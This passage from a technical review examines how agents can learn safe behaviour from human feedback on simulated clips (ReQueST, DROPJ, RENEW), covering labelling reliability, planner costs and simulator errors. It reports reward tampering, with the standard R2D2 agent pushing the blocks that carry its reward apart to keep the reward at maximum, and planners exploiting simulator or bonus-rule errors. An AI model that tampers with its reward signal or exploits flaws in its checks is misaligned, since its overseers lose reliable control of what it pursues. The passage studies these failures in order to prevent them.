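With the best weights, the car trained with reasons (DROPJ) stayed off the grass throughout its ten test drives, while the car trained on plain preferences with ties allowed spent 6.3% of its steps there (p = 0.0215). The DROPJ car's return was about 13% lower (p = 0.0058). Compared with a version that didn't allow ties, the DROPJ car was also significantly safer (p = 0.0036), but its return was not significantly lower (p = 0.16). The DROPJ car slowed down for bends, while the others often kept going and briefly ran onto the grass or spun out. The safety questions added less than a second per pair.

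These tests used only one model from each method, as did the earlier comparison of DROS with ReQueST. The researchers trained another DROPJ model on a second person's answers, which provides some evidence about differences between labellers. This model also stayed off the grass, with a return of 2,086.

### Several hazards at once

In the version with potholes and other cars, the person names the most serious hazard in either clip and then picks the better clip. Each hazard has its own weight, which becomes the target when the person names that hazard. Each answer took about nine seconds. The researchers used 1,000 queries with potholes and 1,500 after adding other cars, or roughly 2.4 and 3.8 hours of work.

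The designer can use the weights to choose which hazards the car avoids most. With only potholes on the road, lowering the pothole weight from 1 to 0.95 produced a car that almost never left the road but hit more potholes. Lowering the grass weight by the same amount had the opposite effect, and the car would drive onto the grass to keep its distance from a pothole. When other cars were present, changes of just 0.02 altered how the car traded off hazards. This is less surprising given that a target of 0.98 limits the gap to about 3.9, while a target of 1 doesn't limit it.

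The hazards also affect one another. When the researchers lowered the weight for hitting other cars, collisions increased as expected, but so did contact with potholes, because collisions often pushed the car into them. The researchers call this the *carry-over effect*. The reverse also happened, since a car slowed by a pothole was more likely to be hit from behind.

Ordinary preferences also contained information about safety, because the labeller tended to reject clips in which the car was heading for an obstacle, even if the clip ended before the car reached it. Reducing the weight of ordinary preferences from 1 to 0.75 therefore weakened this safety signal. Collisions became rarer, but the car spent more time on the grass and hit more potholes. Here too, giving every hazard more weight than performance did not make the car safer overall.

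The DROPJ paper expresses the hope that standard weights will emerge for common tasks, or that an algorithm could learn them. Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2025), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, instead collect preferences along with a separate safe-or-unsafe label for each clip, and treat safety as a constraint that the policy must satisfy while it maximizes reward. This states the requirement more directly than a weight does. However, their method learns a policy without an explicit reward model, which a ReQueST-style planner would need to score its plans and a person could inspect before deployment.

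In DROPJ, a reason changes how far apart the two returns should be, but the network still has to learn which part of the picture was unsafe. Two recent methods address this weakness by using the content of the reason, though neither was designed for simulated clips of accidents. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* represents trajectories and written reasons in the same mathematical space, where each reason indicates a direction that should affect the reward. The learned rewards can also transfer to new tasks that share the same reasons. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a robot's reward model on preferences together with labels for the reasons behind them, such as safety, smoothness or predictability.

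### How reliable are the answers?

To check whether people agree, DROPJ had two annotators answer the same 600 queries. It calls a pair *critical* if at least one clip shows something unsafe.

| | Critical pairs | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Both answered and agreed | 287 | 75 |
| Both answered and disagreed | 6 | 22 |
| Only one answered | 32 | 6 |
| Total | 325 | 103 |

Both annotators skipped the remaining 172 queries, often because the simulator had produced something impossible or the case was ambiguous. Of the pairs both answered, they disagreed on about 2% of the critical ones and 23% of the others.

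The 2% figure is encouraging, but it leaves out many of the hardest cases, which only one person was willing to judge. Counting those pairs as disagreements raises the rate for critical pairs to about 12%. Typical disputes concerned a car that briefly veered towards the grass or took a bend close to the kerb. Judgements on these cases determine the model's boundary between safe and unsafe. The second annotator treated most of them as safe, and the car trained on those answers drove near the edge of the road slightly more often.

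When the researchers deliberately corrupted 60% of the answers about non-critical pairs, plain preferences became much less effective, but the car trained with DROPJ lost only a little return and still stayed almost entirely on the road. A wrong answer about two safe clips can do only limited damage in DROPJ because its target stays between 0.25 and 0.75. Another possible reason is that the car learned most of its driving from the critical pairs, which make up about three quarters of the pairs that at least one annotator answered.

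Errors in critical pairs were far more harmful. DROPJ was somewhat robust to error rates of up to 10% in these pairs, but it failed beyond 15%, as did the methods without reasons. The loss function helps explain this, because reversing a random 10% of the answers has the same average effect on training as lowering the safety target from 1 to 0.9. In the weighting experiment, the car trained with the 0.9 target spent 11.7% of its steps on the grass. Real disagreements may do less damage than random ones at the same rate, because they occur mostly in borderline cases.

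Software can catch some of these mistakes. The DROPJ researchers trained several reward models on answers they knew to be correct, then flagged new answers that differed from the models' predictions or on which the models disagreed. In a preliminary test, this easily identified clear oversights. Rahtz and colleagues trained a small reward model on all their sketches, corrected the sketches it fitted worst, and repeated this until they found no more problems. Both checks look for answers that are inconsistent with the rest, so they are unlikely to flag the answers of a labeller who misunderstands the same hazard every time.

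## Deploying the agent and what the tests measured

Once people are satisfied with the reward model, the agent can act in the real environment using model predictive control, without more training. In all the tests below, the "real" environment is a computer program, so researchers can count accidents without anyone being hurt.

### How the planner chooses actions

In the 3D arena of Rahtz and colleagues, the planner repeats one cycle throughout each episode:

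1. The encoder reads all the camera images from the episode so far and summarizes them as the simulator's starting state.
2. The software generates 128 random action sequences of 100 steps each. Every sequence turns left or right for a random number of steps and then drives forward for the rest.
3. The simulator predicts the picture after each action, and the reward model scores each picture.
4. The software adds up the scores for each sequence and picks the sequence with the highest total.
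5. The robot carries out the first 50 actions of that sequence, and the cycle starts again from its new position.

The total for sequence $n$, planned at time $t$, is

$$\hat R^{\,n} = \sum_{k=1}^{100} 0.99^{\,k-1}\; \hat r^{\,n}_{t+k}$$

where $\hat r^{\,n}_{t+k}$ is the predicted reward $k$ steps ahead. The factor 0.99 is the discount, which makes later rewards count for less. A score at step 50 counts for 61% of its value, and one at step 100 for 37%.

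A plan covers about 1.7 seconds of movement, and the robot acts on the first half. The second half lets the planner reject a route that scores well for 50 steps and then goes over the edge. If every turn length is equally likely, about half of the candidate sequences only turn for the first 50 steps. The robot can turn on the spot without falling, so it nearly always has a harmless option, which a car at speed would not have.

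The planner's total also includes a programmed 100-point bonus for eating an apple, which applies when the predicted reward reaches 0.7 and then drops to 0.1 or less within 15 steps. After discounting, an apple eaten at step 20 adds about 83 points, while staying right beside the edge for all 100 steps loses only about 63. The contractors' instructions put avoiding the edge ahead of eating apples, but the bonus can reverse that order. A plan that goes quickly from an apple to a hazard could also receive the bonus without eating anything, because the predicted reward drops to −1. The deployed robot rarely fell, so such plans can't have caused many falls on the platform.

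In 2019, Reddy and colleagues used a different planner, which improves a single action sequence by gradient ascent. The agent carries out only the first action and then plans again. It planned 50 steps ahead in Car Racing and 500 steps ahead on the square map with the trap. The agent can cross that map diagonally in 142 steps, so 500 was more than enough for the whole journey.

### What planning costs

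A full episode of 900 steps requires 18 plans, and so 230,400 predicted pictures. Rahtz and colleagues spread the work over 50 machines, but an episode still took about 15 minutes. The same episode lasts 15 seconds at the arena's normal speed, so the robot ran about 60 times slower than real time. It needed about 50 seconds of computing before each stretch of driving. This delay is workable because the arena stands still while the software plans, but it would be too long for driving in traffic.

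Planning takes a lot of computation partly because the reward model in the 3D arena scores pictures, so the decoder has to produce one for every predicted step. In Car Racing, the reward model of Reddy and colleagues takes the simulator's compressed numbers as input, so the planner can skip producing pictures. The 50 machines also used ordinary processors, and planning could probably be much faster on graphics processors.

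### What a simulator error does to a plan

A planner that picks the plan with the highest predicted total tends to pick one whose total it has overestimated. Suppose all 128 plans are equally good, and each predicted total has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The chosen plan's predicted total will be too high by about $2.6\sigma$ on average. When a plan scores well because of the simulator's errors, this is called *model exploitation*, and the risk grows with the number of plans the planner compares.

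In the 3D arena, predicted apples sometimes disappeared and reappeared as the robot moved. If an apple fades from the prediction as the robot approaches it, a good plan scores lower and the robot may go elsewhere. If the apple vanishes just after the predicted reward passes 0.7, the drop could trigger the bonus, and the planner would count an apple the robot is going to miss.

Frequent replanning limits the damage from simulator errors, because each new plan starts from real camera images. But the robot carries out 50 actions between plans, so if the simulator puts the edge 30 steps too far away, the robot may go over it before the software uses another image. Carrying out fewer actions per plan would reduce this risk but require proportionally more computing. With one action per plan, as in 2019, an episode would take about 12 hours on the same 50 machines.

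Some errors also affected the design of the tests. When the red blocks were missing from the first image of an episode, the simulator generated blocks in arbitrary places. Rahtz and colleagues therefore started the robot only where the blocks were likely to be in view. On the platform, it also always started facing the centre, which made both freely accessible apples more likely to appear in the first image. A robot in a building would often have to start with the important objects out of view.

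### The three tests of 2019

Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with methods that collect their queries by acting in the training environment. One acts on the planner's current estimate of good behaviour, much as Christiano and colleagues do, and another acts at random. A program labelled every step using the true reward function. Every method could start with a small set of labelled, imperfect demonstrations from the training environment, so on the map the reward model already had some examples of the goal.

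| | What changed between training and test | Simulator | One query | Labels covered by the charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Digits 0 to 4 instead of 5 to 9 | Image generator trained on all ten digits | A single image | About 1,500 |
| Map with a trap | The agent started in the opposite corner | Written by hand | One step from the start to any position | About 400 |
| Car Racing | Nothing | Learned from recordings | A clip of 50 steps | About 25,000 |

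In the map task, ReQueST's reward model classified 100% of the unsafe states as unsafe, and its agent never entered the trap. The other methods identified no unsafe states. Their agents never reached the goal from the new corner, so their 75% failure rate, mentioned earlier, appears to count only the agents caught in the trap.

The same map served as a test of reward hacking, measured by the false positive rate, the share of neutral or unsafe states that the reward model classifies as good. The demonstrations showed neutral states near the starting corner and good ones at the goal, farther up and to the right, so the reward model wrongly predicted that states even farther in that direction would be good too. ReQueST's first high-reward queries therefore landed in the upper right corner, where the simulated user labelled them neutral. After a few more queries, the high-reward ones were concentrated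 inside the goal. By the end, ReQueST's model rarely classified a neutral or unsafe state as good, while the models trained on real behaviour still made the original error.

The false positive rate is only an indirect measure of reward hacking. It averages over a fixed set of states from 100 expert and 100 random trajectories, but an agent heads for whichever state the reward model scores highest. A model could have a very low rate and still contain one wrongly rewarded spot that the planner finds every time. The agent's success in reaching the goal is better evidence, since a serious hack would have led it elsewhere.

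In the digit test, the agent's action is to name the digit in an image. The comparison method obtained labels only for images of the digits 5 to 9, and the test contained only the digits 0 to 4. Without labelled examples of the test digits, the method could not learn their names and was bound to fail. ReQueST, which could generate images of the missing digits, did substantially better. The test shows what labels add when a generator can already produce the unfamiliar cases.

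In Car Racing, ReQueST outperformed the other methods by a wide margin even though the training and test conditions were identical. Reddy and colleagues explain that the other methods produced repetitive clips that seldom showed the car off the road, so the reward models trained on those clips could not accurately separate good, neutral and unsafe steps. ReQueST's agent also drove faster and covered more new road than the cautious demonstrator who supplied the first labels.

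The Car Racing score adds points for new road and subtracts points for leaving it, so readers can't tell from a higher total how often the car went onto the grass. The number of labels is also large for a method meant to save people's time. At 1.7 seconds per step, the time measured in the later DROPJ experiments, 25,000 labels would take nearly 12 hours.

In another experiment, the comparison method used the same simulator but chose queries at random. ReQueST scored significantly higher in Car Racing and learned faster on the digit and map tasks. Choosing queries deliberately therefore helped beyond the benefit of having a simulator.

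### What the 2019 results rest on

The result on the map is less impressive than the figures of 100% and 0% suggest. The agent can move at most 0.01 of the map's width in a step, but a query could jump from the starting corner to any position, because Reddy and colleagues set the weight on realism to zero and the handwritten dynamics therefore didn't limit the jumps. In effect, the system found the circular goal and the circular trap by querying a program about points on a square.

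The researchers describe the setup as a "sanity check" in which unrestricted queries should do best and physically possible ones should fail. Each query covered only one step, so a physically possible query could not get near the trap.

Car Racing used a learned simulator, but the starting conditions were the same in training and testing, and the car faced no hidden danger. The free search over states produced incomprehensible clips, even with a heavy weight on realism, so the researchers had to start each clip from a real recorded image and make every later state follow from the simulator's predictions.

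None of the three tests combines the two conditions that matter most in practice, learned dynamics and a hazard that the agent would not meet in training. The map has only the hazard, and Car Racing has only the learned dynamics. DeepMind acknowledged that the results covered only simulated domains with fairly simple dynamics, and proposed 3D environments as a next step.

On the digits and the map, ReQueST lost its advantage when the researchers tested under the original training conditions, doing about as well as the other methods or worse. It kept its advantage in Car Racing, probably because the grass is always close and the other methods collected too few examples of it.

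Each learning curve averages three random seeds. On the map, the gap is so large that more seeds would hardly change the ranking. But the 0% crash rate was measured from one starting corner with one trap, so it gives little information about how often the method would fail on other maps.

Testing the algorithm with a perfectly consistent simulated user was reasonable, because any failure then had to come from the method. The 2022 tests replaced both the simulated user and the handwritten dynamics.

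### The arenas of 2022

The 3D arena contains two apples in the open and one behind the switch-operated gate. The robot eats an apple by moving close to it. An episode ends after 900 steps, or earlier if the robot eats the apple behind the gate. The wall and floor colours and the positions of the two apples in the open vary at random.

Rahtz and colleagues built two versions of this arena. The *cliff edge* version is the platform from earlier sections, where a fall also ends the episode. In the *dangerous blocks* version, touching either of two red blocks counts as unsafe. Each version comes in three sizes. The apples stay the same distance from the robot's starting point, but in a larger arena the edges or blocks are farther away and easier to avoid.

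The comparison agent was R2D2, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that learns from its own experience without a dynamics model. It received the true rewards, +1 for each apple and −1 for a fall. The results on the cliff edge were as follows:

| | Apples eaten, out of 3 | Falls |
|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 3 | More than 900 during training, even in the best case |
| ReQueST | 2 on average | 3 to 20 times fewer during training, very few once deployed |
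| Random movement | 1 on average | In about half of the test episodes |

R2D2 always fell at least 900 times, so even after a threefold reduction, the contractors fell about 300 times or more in at least one arena, which is far too many for a machine that could hurt someone.

ReQueST's agent ate two apples on average, but the average doesn't show which one it missed. The apple behind the gate is probably the hardest to get. The reward model gives no points for standing on the switch, and a plan that turns once and then drives straight can't both reach the switch and turn towards the gate. The agent may also have lost apples by eating that apple too early, which ends the episode.

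### Why the standard agent tampered with its rewards

In this version of the arena, the red blocks are obstacles, and the distance between them also transmits the reward to the agent. When they are about a metre apart, the reward is 0. To send a reward of 1, the environment moves one of them, the *offset block*, a metre farther away. The design imitates a machine whose actions can affect its own internal parts.

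If the robot pushes the offset block, the environment puts it back on the next step, but it doesn't correct the position of the other block, the *base block*, until the episode ends. If the robot pushes the base block one metre farther away with 600 steps left, it receives an extra reward of 1 at every step, or 600 in total, while all three apples together are worth 3.

R2D2 learned to push the blocks as far apart as it could. This kept its reward permanently at the maximum, so eating an apple no longer changed it. Training never converged on the intended task. The agent could barely collect apples and touched the blocks a great many times.

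ReQueST was the only method that could do the task in these arenas. Its agent's rewards come from a network that scores predicted pictures, so pushing a block doesn't directly raise them. The contractors had also given the lowest score to every frame in which the robot came too close to a block. The agent still touched blocks more often than it fell off the platform, which Rahtz and colleagues attribute to the smaller arenas, where the blocks are hard to avoid. The two counts aren't directly comparable, since a robot can fall only once per episode but can touch a block many times.

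The result is a good demonstration of one advantage of ReQueST, that people can teach the agent not to tamper with its reward before it has a chance to try, but it is a poor measure of how safe the two algorithms are in general. R2D2 received a very large reward for moving the blocks and no penalty for touching them, so it optimized the reward it was given. A penalty sent through the blocks might not have helped, since the agent could have corrupted that signal too.

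### Was the comparison on the cliff edge fair?

R2D2 had clear advantages over ReQueST. It learned from the true reward function, while ReQueST relied on contractors' sketches of blurry pictures. The researchers also tuned R2D2 on the cliff edge arenas to learn the task in as few steps as possible, which should have reduced its falls.

However, the small penalty worked against safety. When R2D2 falls, it loses one point plus whatever it could still have earned in the episode, which is at most three points in total with two apples left. If a shortcut along the edge raises the expected number of apples by 0.1, it is worth taking even at a 3% risk of falling, so R2D2 had no incentive to become completely safe. Perhaps the larger penalties prevented convergence because R2D2 fell so often at first that moving at all looked like a mistake. If so, a penalty that started small and grew during training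 might have worked better.

The timing of the feedback probably had more effect on the number of falls. R2D2 received a penalty only after falling, whereas the contractors' sketches gave ReQueST's reward model a warning zone near the edge. R2D2 might have learned from near misses and fallen less often if it had also been penalized for approaching the edge. Because that version wasn't tested, the comparison can't separate the benefit of learning from hypothetical accidents from the benefit of a warning zone.

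The ratio of 3 to 20 also depends on when the researchers stopped collecting data. Half as many recordings would have meant roughly half as many contractor falls and a ratio twice as large, but a somewhat worse simulator. R2D2's total also depends on when the researchers considered its training complete.

These objections are more about how large ReQueST's advantage is than whether it has one. An agent that learns about cliffs only by falling has to fall at least a few times, whatever the penalty for falling. ReQueST doesn't require any falls if the people who record the driving are careful enough.

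A harder test would include a comparison with a method designed for safe exploration. *Trial without Error* (2017) describes one in which a person watches an agent play Atari games for four hours and blocks catastrophic actions. A trained classifier then takes over the blocking. This method prevented every catastrophe when the dangers were simple. When they were more complex, it reduced the number of catastrophes but did not eliminate them, and the agent found situations in which the classifier failed. Rahtz and colleagues cite this work but did not include a human blocker in their tests. They wrote that a comparison with constrained reinforcement learning, using a constraint learned from people, would be "invaluable".

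### Tuning and repeated runs

Rahtz and colleagues chose the reward model's settings by running agents in the "real" arena and comparing the results, because the error on held-out sketches was a poor guide. They note that this would not be possible in a real-world application. The reported training accidents exclude any falls by agents during this selection. A robotics team would have to choose its settings another way or accept accidents during tuning.

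For each arena, the researchers trained three reward models from different random seeds and evaluated each one five times, with 100 episodes each time. This gives 15 runs and 1,500 episodes per arena, far more than in 2019. But all three reward models used the same sketches and simulator, so the spread of the results reflects chance in training and planning, not what would happen with other contractors or a new set of recordings.

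The published bars show the median of the 15 runs, with error bars at the 25th and 75th percentiles. This suits the number of apples, where a typical run is of most interest, but is less suitable for accidents, where the worst runs matter most. If 12 of the 15 runs had no falls and the other three had many, the median and both percentiles would be zero.

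## Errors in simulated queries and how to find them

Unlike a recording of real events, a simulated clip may clearly show something impossible. It may also be too blurred to judge. In either case, the reward model still learns from the person's answer. Designers can introduce another error after labelling by combining the learned reward with a hand-written rule that rewards the wrong behaviour.

### Composed images that people can't label

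In 1992, Baum and Lang made an early attempt to have people label composed images of handwritten characters, which failed because the queries were unclear. Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997), in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries*, report that a typical query was a blur midway between a 5 and a 7, and that people gave very inconsistent answers. They add that psychologists find the same inconsistency whenever people have to say exactly where a concept ends.

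Blur was therefore only part of the problem. An algorithm often learns most from questions near the boundary between two classes, where people answer least reliably. For the robot on the platform, the equivalent of the blurred digit is a clip in which it stops at a distance from the edge that one person calls safe and another calls too close, and a sharper picture doesn't settle their disagreement.

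Angluin and colleagues studied learning when people may answer "I don't know" and the learner can also propose a complete rule and receive a counterexample. They showed that any class of rules an algorithm can learn efficiently despite some wrong answers can also be learned efficiently when those answers are "I don't know" instead. They left the converse open. This result is a good argument for letting people decline to answer. But one version of the theory lets the final rule classify the unanswered examples either way, because nobody could be sure about them. That is reasonable for a smudged digit, but a blurred picture from a robot's camera may show a state that is dangerous.

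Better image generators removed some of the blur. *Generative Adversarial Active Learning* (Zhu and Bento, 2017) created queries with a generative adversarial network, which is trained to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. It produced recognizable 5s and 7s. When the researchers tried photographs, labellers could not confidently identify most of the generated cats and dogs, so the researchers switched to cars and horses, whose shapes are easier to tell apart. Today's video generators draw far better animals but still make other kinds of mistakes, such as the object that appeared from nowhere beside a gripper in the Veo robot clips.

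ReQueST's digit experiment avoided the difficulty of human labelling by using a program to label the images. Reddy and colleagues describe the images with the greatest disagreement as ambiguous but coherent. The program compared them with digits whose labels it already had, so it always gave the same image the same label.

Changing the question can help too. Huijser and van Gemert (2017), in *Active Decision Boundary Annotation with Deep Generative Models*, show a row of generated images in which, for example, a 0 gradually turns into an 8, and ask where the change happens. On all three of their datasets, these answers produced better classifiers than the same number of single-image labels. In the platform example, a person could mark the first clip that is too close in a row of clips where the robot stops closer and closer to the edge.

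Another option is to label the queries with a calculation instead of asking a person. *A comprehensive survey on deep active learning in medical image analysis* (2023) describes a project that generated heart-scan images and labelled them with a physics simulation. The project used labels up to ten times as efficiently as random generation did. This works only where a trustworthy calculation can replace human judgement, and ReQueST is meant for tasks where no such calculation is available.

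### Fading apples and invented blocks

The two main visual errors in Rahtz and colleagues' 3D arena were apples that appeared and disappeared as the robot moved, and long predictions that became a jumble of colours. The researchers attribute these errors more to their network's design than to a lack of data.

The invented red blocks appear when the real blocks are out of view in the first image. The simulator then has no information about where they are, but every arena of that type in its training data contained blocks, so it draws some anyway. A better network would lack the same information. Starting the clip from a short recording in which the robot looks around would help, and this is possible because the encoder accepts a history of images.

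If the contractors weren't sure about a half-transparent apple, they were to treat it as absent. If an apple vanished and came back, they were to count it as a new one. When the video became too blurred to follow, they were to draw the curve at 0.

These rules make the labels more consistent, but some are still wrong. If an apple fades as the robot approaches it, the curve drops during good behaviour. The reward model scores each picture separately, so it may learn a score of 0 from one picture of a faint apple and 0.75 from another that looks nearly the same. The model's predictions rose and fell as apples faded in and out, and sometimes failed to increase as the robot got closer. In rare cases, the model failed to respond to an apple in plain view.

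Scoring blur as 0 teaches the reward model that an unreadable picture is as harmless as a clear view of a wall, which also scores 0. Suppose the simulated scene dissolves into blur soon after the robot crosses the platform's edge. One plan spends ten steps near the edge at −1 each and then 90 steps in the blur, while another turns on the spot near the edge for all 100 steps. If these were the only plans available, the robot would drive off the edge, because the first plan has a discounted total of about −10 and the second about −63.

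The deployed robot rarely fell, so this can't have happened often. Still, it would be safer to keep the score from the last clear frame until the picture is sharp again. Giving every blurred frame the lowest score would be too cautious, because the robot would then avoid anything the simulator draws badly, including some of the apples.

### What a skip button leaves out

*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, the DROPJ paper, gives labellers a skip button. Skipping keeps a bad guess out of the training data, but it doesn't make the planner avoid the skipped situation. The reward model still scores similar pictures, based only on what it learned elsewhere.

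In the test with two annotators, both skipped 29% of the queries. Skipping became more common when the researchers added potholes and other cars, because the simulator made more mistakes. This is one reason they used more queries for those tests. If a simulator draws crashes badly, skipping will remove a larger share of the crashes than of the ordinary driving from the data.

Labellers were also told to skip a pair, even when the clips were clear, if one showed the car returning from the grass to the road and the other showed it leaving the road or staying on the grass. Both clips were unsafe, so the researchers did not want to reward the first, but calling them equal seemed misleading. As a result, no answer directly taught the model that returning to the road is better than staying on the grass. The planner may still steer back because pictures of the road score higher, but researchers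 who care about recovery from mistakes should ask labellers to compare such clips.

Tests with simulated users miss errors in simulated queries. Car Racing's reward function can't label a simulated picture because it needs the positions of the car and the road tiles, which the picture doesn't supply. According to the DROPJ paper, ReQueST's simulated user in this game was a model trained on many real drives. Such a model labels every picture, however distorted.

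### Clear pictures of impossible events

Sharp simulated images can mislead people more than blurred ones, because people see no reason to skip the query. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) gives the example of two simulated routes through a maze. One reaches the goal in seven steps, and the other takes three because it passes through a wall. A person asked which route does the task better may well choose the shorter one.

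When a simulated clip shows the robot passing through a wall, the type of label determines how much harm the error does. If a person scores each step by its distance from the goal, the scores are correct, since being near the goal is good, and the error stays in the simulator. If the person prefers the whole clip to another, training raises the predicted reward of every step in it, including the step inside the wall, so the reward model adds to the simulator's error. In both cases the planner may choose the route through the wall, and the real robot then drives into it.

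A common response is to penalize plans wherever the simulator is uncertain, as Sim-OPRL does. This keeps the robot away from places it might need to go. Recording more behaviour in those places would fix the simulator, but may be dangerous. Bhamidipaty and colleagues instead ask people which of two simulated clips is more *realistic*, and train the simulator on the answers.

Their method uses the same Bradley–Terry formula as reward learning from preferences, but replaces a clip's predicted return with its log-likelihood under the simulator:

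$$\ell_\theta(\sigma)=\sum_{t}\log \hat T_\theta(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t), \qquad P(\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\ell_\theta(\sigma^0)-\ell_\theta(\sigma^1))}}$$

Here $\hat T_\theta$ is the dynamics model, $\sigma^0$ and $\sigma^1$ are the two clips, and $P$ is the predicted probability that the person finds the first more realistic. Suppose the robot drives at a wall, and the dynamics model gives a 60% chance that it passes through and a 20% chance that it stops. For one-step clips, the formula gives a probability of $0.2/(0.2+0.6)=0.25$ that the person will call stopping more realistic. If the person chooses stopping, training raises the model's probability of stopping relative to passing through.

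The answer gives no information about the outcomes that make up the remaining 20%. A recording of the robot hitting the wall would have shown the correct outcome directly. Preferences are therefore an inefficient way to learn physics from scratch. In small puzzle games, Bhamidipaty and colleagues needed around a million preferences to reach an error comparable to that from 1,000 recorded steps. A million answers would take nearly 2,000 hours at 7.1 seconds per comparison, the time measured for DROPJ's longer clips.

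### Repairing a simulator with RENEW

RENEW collects labels where an existing simulator is probably wrong. It trains three dynamics models and measures how much their predictions of the next state differ. It then generates steps from random actions, starting more often in states where this disagreement is high. After each round of labeling and retraining, it measures the disagreement again.

The experiments used mazes and started from simulators trained on only 500 recorded steps. Every method received 1,600 preference labels. The table gives the share of steps that the simulator predicted correctly.

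| Maze | Before repair | Starting states chosen at random | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 by 5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| 10 by 10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| 15 by 15 | 87.8% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| 20 by 20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

This budget is feasible, since 1,600 comparisons at the same 7.1 seconds each would take a little over three hours. The work might go faster because picking the most realistic of four candidates gives three comparisons at once.

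At 97.2% accuracy, the simulator still makes errors that a planner can find. If the errors were spread evenly, 43% of 20-step plans would contain at least one wrong step, down from 93% before the repair. A planner that compares many plans may select faulty ones more often. Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured the simulator's errors and uncertainty, but not whether an agent exploited the simulator less after the repair.

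A program supplied all the labels by checking each simulated step against the true one. People would miss small errors that the program caught, but they should be good at spotting a robot that passes through a wall. The researchers cite a set of 67,000 human annotations in which people reliably judged physical mistakes in generated video.

Choosing which states to label also helped preserve the simulator's existing accuracy. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, 100,000 labels on randomly chosen states made the simulator worse, while RENEW improved it. One likely reason is that when both candidate steps are wrong, the label reinforces the less wrong one. Random selection may do this in states where the simulator had been right.

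The results were weaker on two simple tasks with continuous motion, which are closer to robotics. When the labeller compared two candidates at a time, random selection beat RENEW on both tasks. Two predictions drawn from the same smooth distribution tend to be nearly identical, so comparing them provides little information. Disagreement between the models was also a less reliable sign of their errors. In any task, RENEW will rarely select a query about a wall if all three models predict with high confidence that the robot can drive through it.

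### The apple bonus

Rahtz and colleagues' reward sketches scored the robot by its distance from the nearest visible apple. A robot maximizing that score would walk up to an apple and stay there, since eating the apple makes the score drop. The researchers therefore added the 100-point bonus whenever a high predicted reward suddenly dropped, which they took to mean that the robot had eaten the apple.

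Turning away from an apple produces the same pattern. The contractors' rules said to draw the curve at 0 as soon as no apple was visible, whatever the reason. The deployed robot could therefore keep collecting the bonus from an uneaten apple by turning away and looking back, whereas it could collect the bonus only once from an apple it ate. The planner's candidate plans included long turns on the spot, which could trigger the bonus beside an apple without any further driving.

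The rule could also fail to give the bonus when the robot ate an apple. For example, the reward model's score for a very close apple might peak at 0.68, just below the bonus threshold of 0.7. Such small differences were common because contractors found it hard to judge distances in blurry pictures.

Rahtz and colleagues conclude that a project should consider carefully at the start whether a reward model without memory is enough. For example, a single frame with no apple in it can't show whether the robot ate the apple or turned away, but several consecutive frames can, because the apple slides sideways out of view when the robot turns.

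Memory alone would not have solved the problem. The version of their reward model trained on good, neutral and unsafe labels received five frames at a time, but it had too few examples of eating to learn from. The reward model that Reddy and colleagues used for Car Racing also had a form of memory, because it received the simulator's 256 memory numbers along with the compressed picture. The same approach might have worked in the arena, but the reward model would then depend on information that the labeller can't see in any one frame.

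The task also had several stages, one for each apple, and a sketch based on distance starts again at each stage. The curve could instead keep rising as the robot completes more of the task, but the person drawing it would have to remember everything that had happened in the episode so far, which is difficult when the clips last less than a second.

### Checks before deployment

Rahtz and colleagues describe checks in the order that a project's parts are built. The first is to watch many recordings at once, at high speed. The team also used the arena's true rewards to confirm that enough recordings included eating an apple. These rewards aren't available for a real robot, so they suggest labelling some recordings by hand and training classifiers to find important situations in the rest.

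The next check uses *held-out rollouts*, which are recordings kept out of training. The team gave the simulator the starting image and actions from each one and compared its pictures with the real ones. In all six arenas, the final error on these recordings was about twice the error on the training recordings. Watching the videos also matters, because the average error over pixels can be low even when an apple is missing. Held-out rollouts test the simulator only on what the contractors happened to do.

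A person can also move around inside the simulator with the keyboard and try things that held-out recordings might not include, such as the researchers' example of walking off the edge backwards. Once a reward model exists, the software can overlay a graph of the model's predictions as the person moves. The researchers used this to check how consistently the score responded to apples, including whether it responded to the one behind the closed gate. If the graph included the bonus, walking up to an apple and turning away would have revealed the fault in the bonus.

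The labels need checking too. Ranking the sketches by how badly a small reward model fits them puts likely mistakes at the top. The team also counted the sketches with values above 0.7 or below −0.7. If hardly any fall below −0.7, the reward model has too few examples of danger to learn from, even if each sketch is accurate.

ReQueST's own queries can also help people decide when to stop labelling. Reddy and colleagues suggest that they can stop when the high- and low-reward clips look right and the clips with the most disagreement are ambiguous. If a person finds those ambiguous-looking clips easy to label, the model still has something simple to learn, but if the person can't decide either, more answers will mostly add the inconsistency that Baum and Lang ran into. The 2022 team could not use this check because they had dropped the search for disagreement.

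Some faults appear only after the agent starts to act. The software can then start the simulator from the point where the real robot went wrong, and a person can drive on from there to see what the models predict. It can also replay the plans that the planner rejected. In one episode, the robot had an apple in view but turned and went the other way. The rejected plans included going to the apple, but the reward model had not responded to it. Replays of this kind can separate several causes:

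| What the rejected plans show | Where to look |
|---|---|
| None of them goes to the apple | The planner's choice of candidates |
| One does, but the apple fades from the predicted pictures | The simulator |
| The apple stays clear, but the score stays low | The reward model and its labels |
| The score rises, but another plan scores higher | The bonus, or a simulator error in the winning plan |

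None of these checks covers conditions that the simulator never generates. In the DROPJ experiments, the car still drove well when only the road or only the grass changed colour, but much worse when both did. The reward model had probably learned to favour grey and penalise green. The paper suggests varying colours, textures and lighting in the recordings from the start.

### Choosing settings without real accidents

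A natural final test would be to run the finished agent inside the simulator for whole episodes, but Rahtz and colleagues say that their simulators did not stay coherent for long enough or match the arena closely enough. An agent could also look excellent by exploiting an error in the simulator, so the test would be more convincing in a second simulator trained separately on other recordings.

Without such a test, the team needed another way to compare reward models trained with different settings. The error on held-out sketches was a poor guide, partly because of the bonus. For example, one model might score every frame 0.1 too low, while another might be perfect except that it scores the closest views of apples at 0.65 instead of 1. If those views make up 2% of frames, the second model's squared error is about a quarter of the first's, yet only the first model can trigger the bonus.

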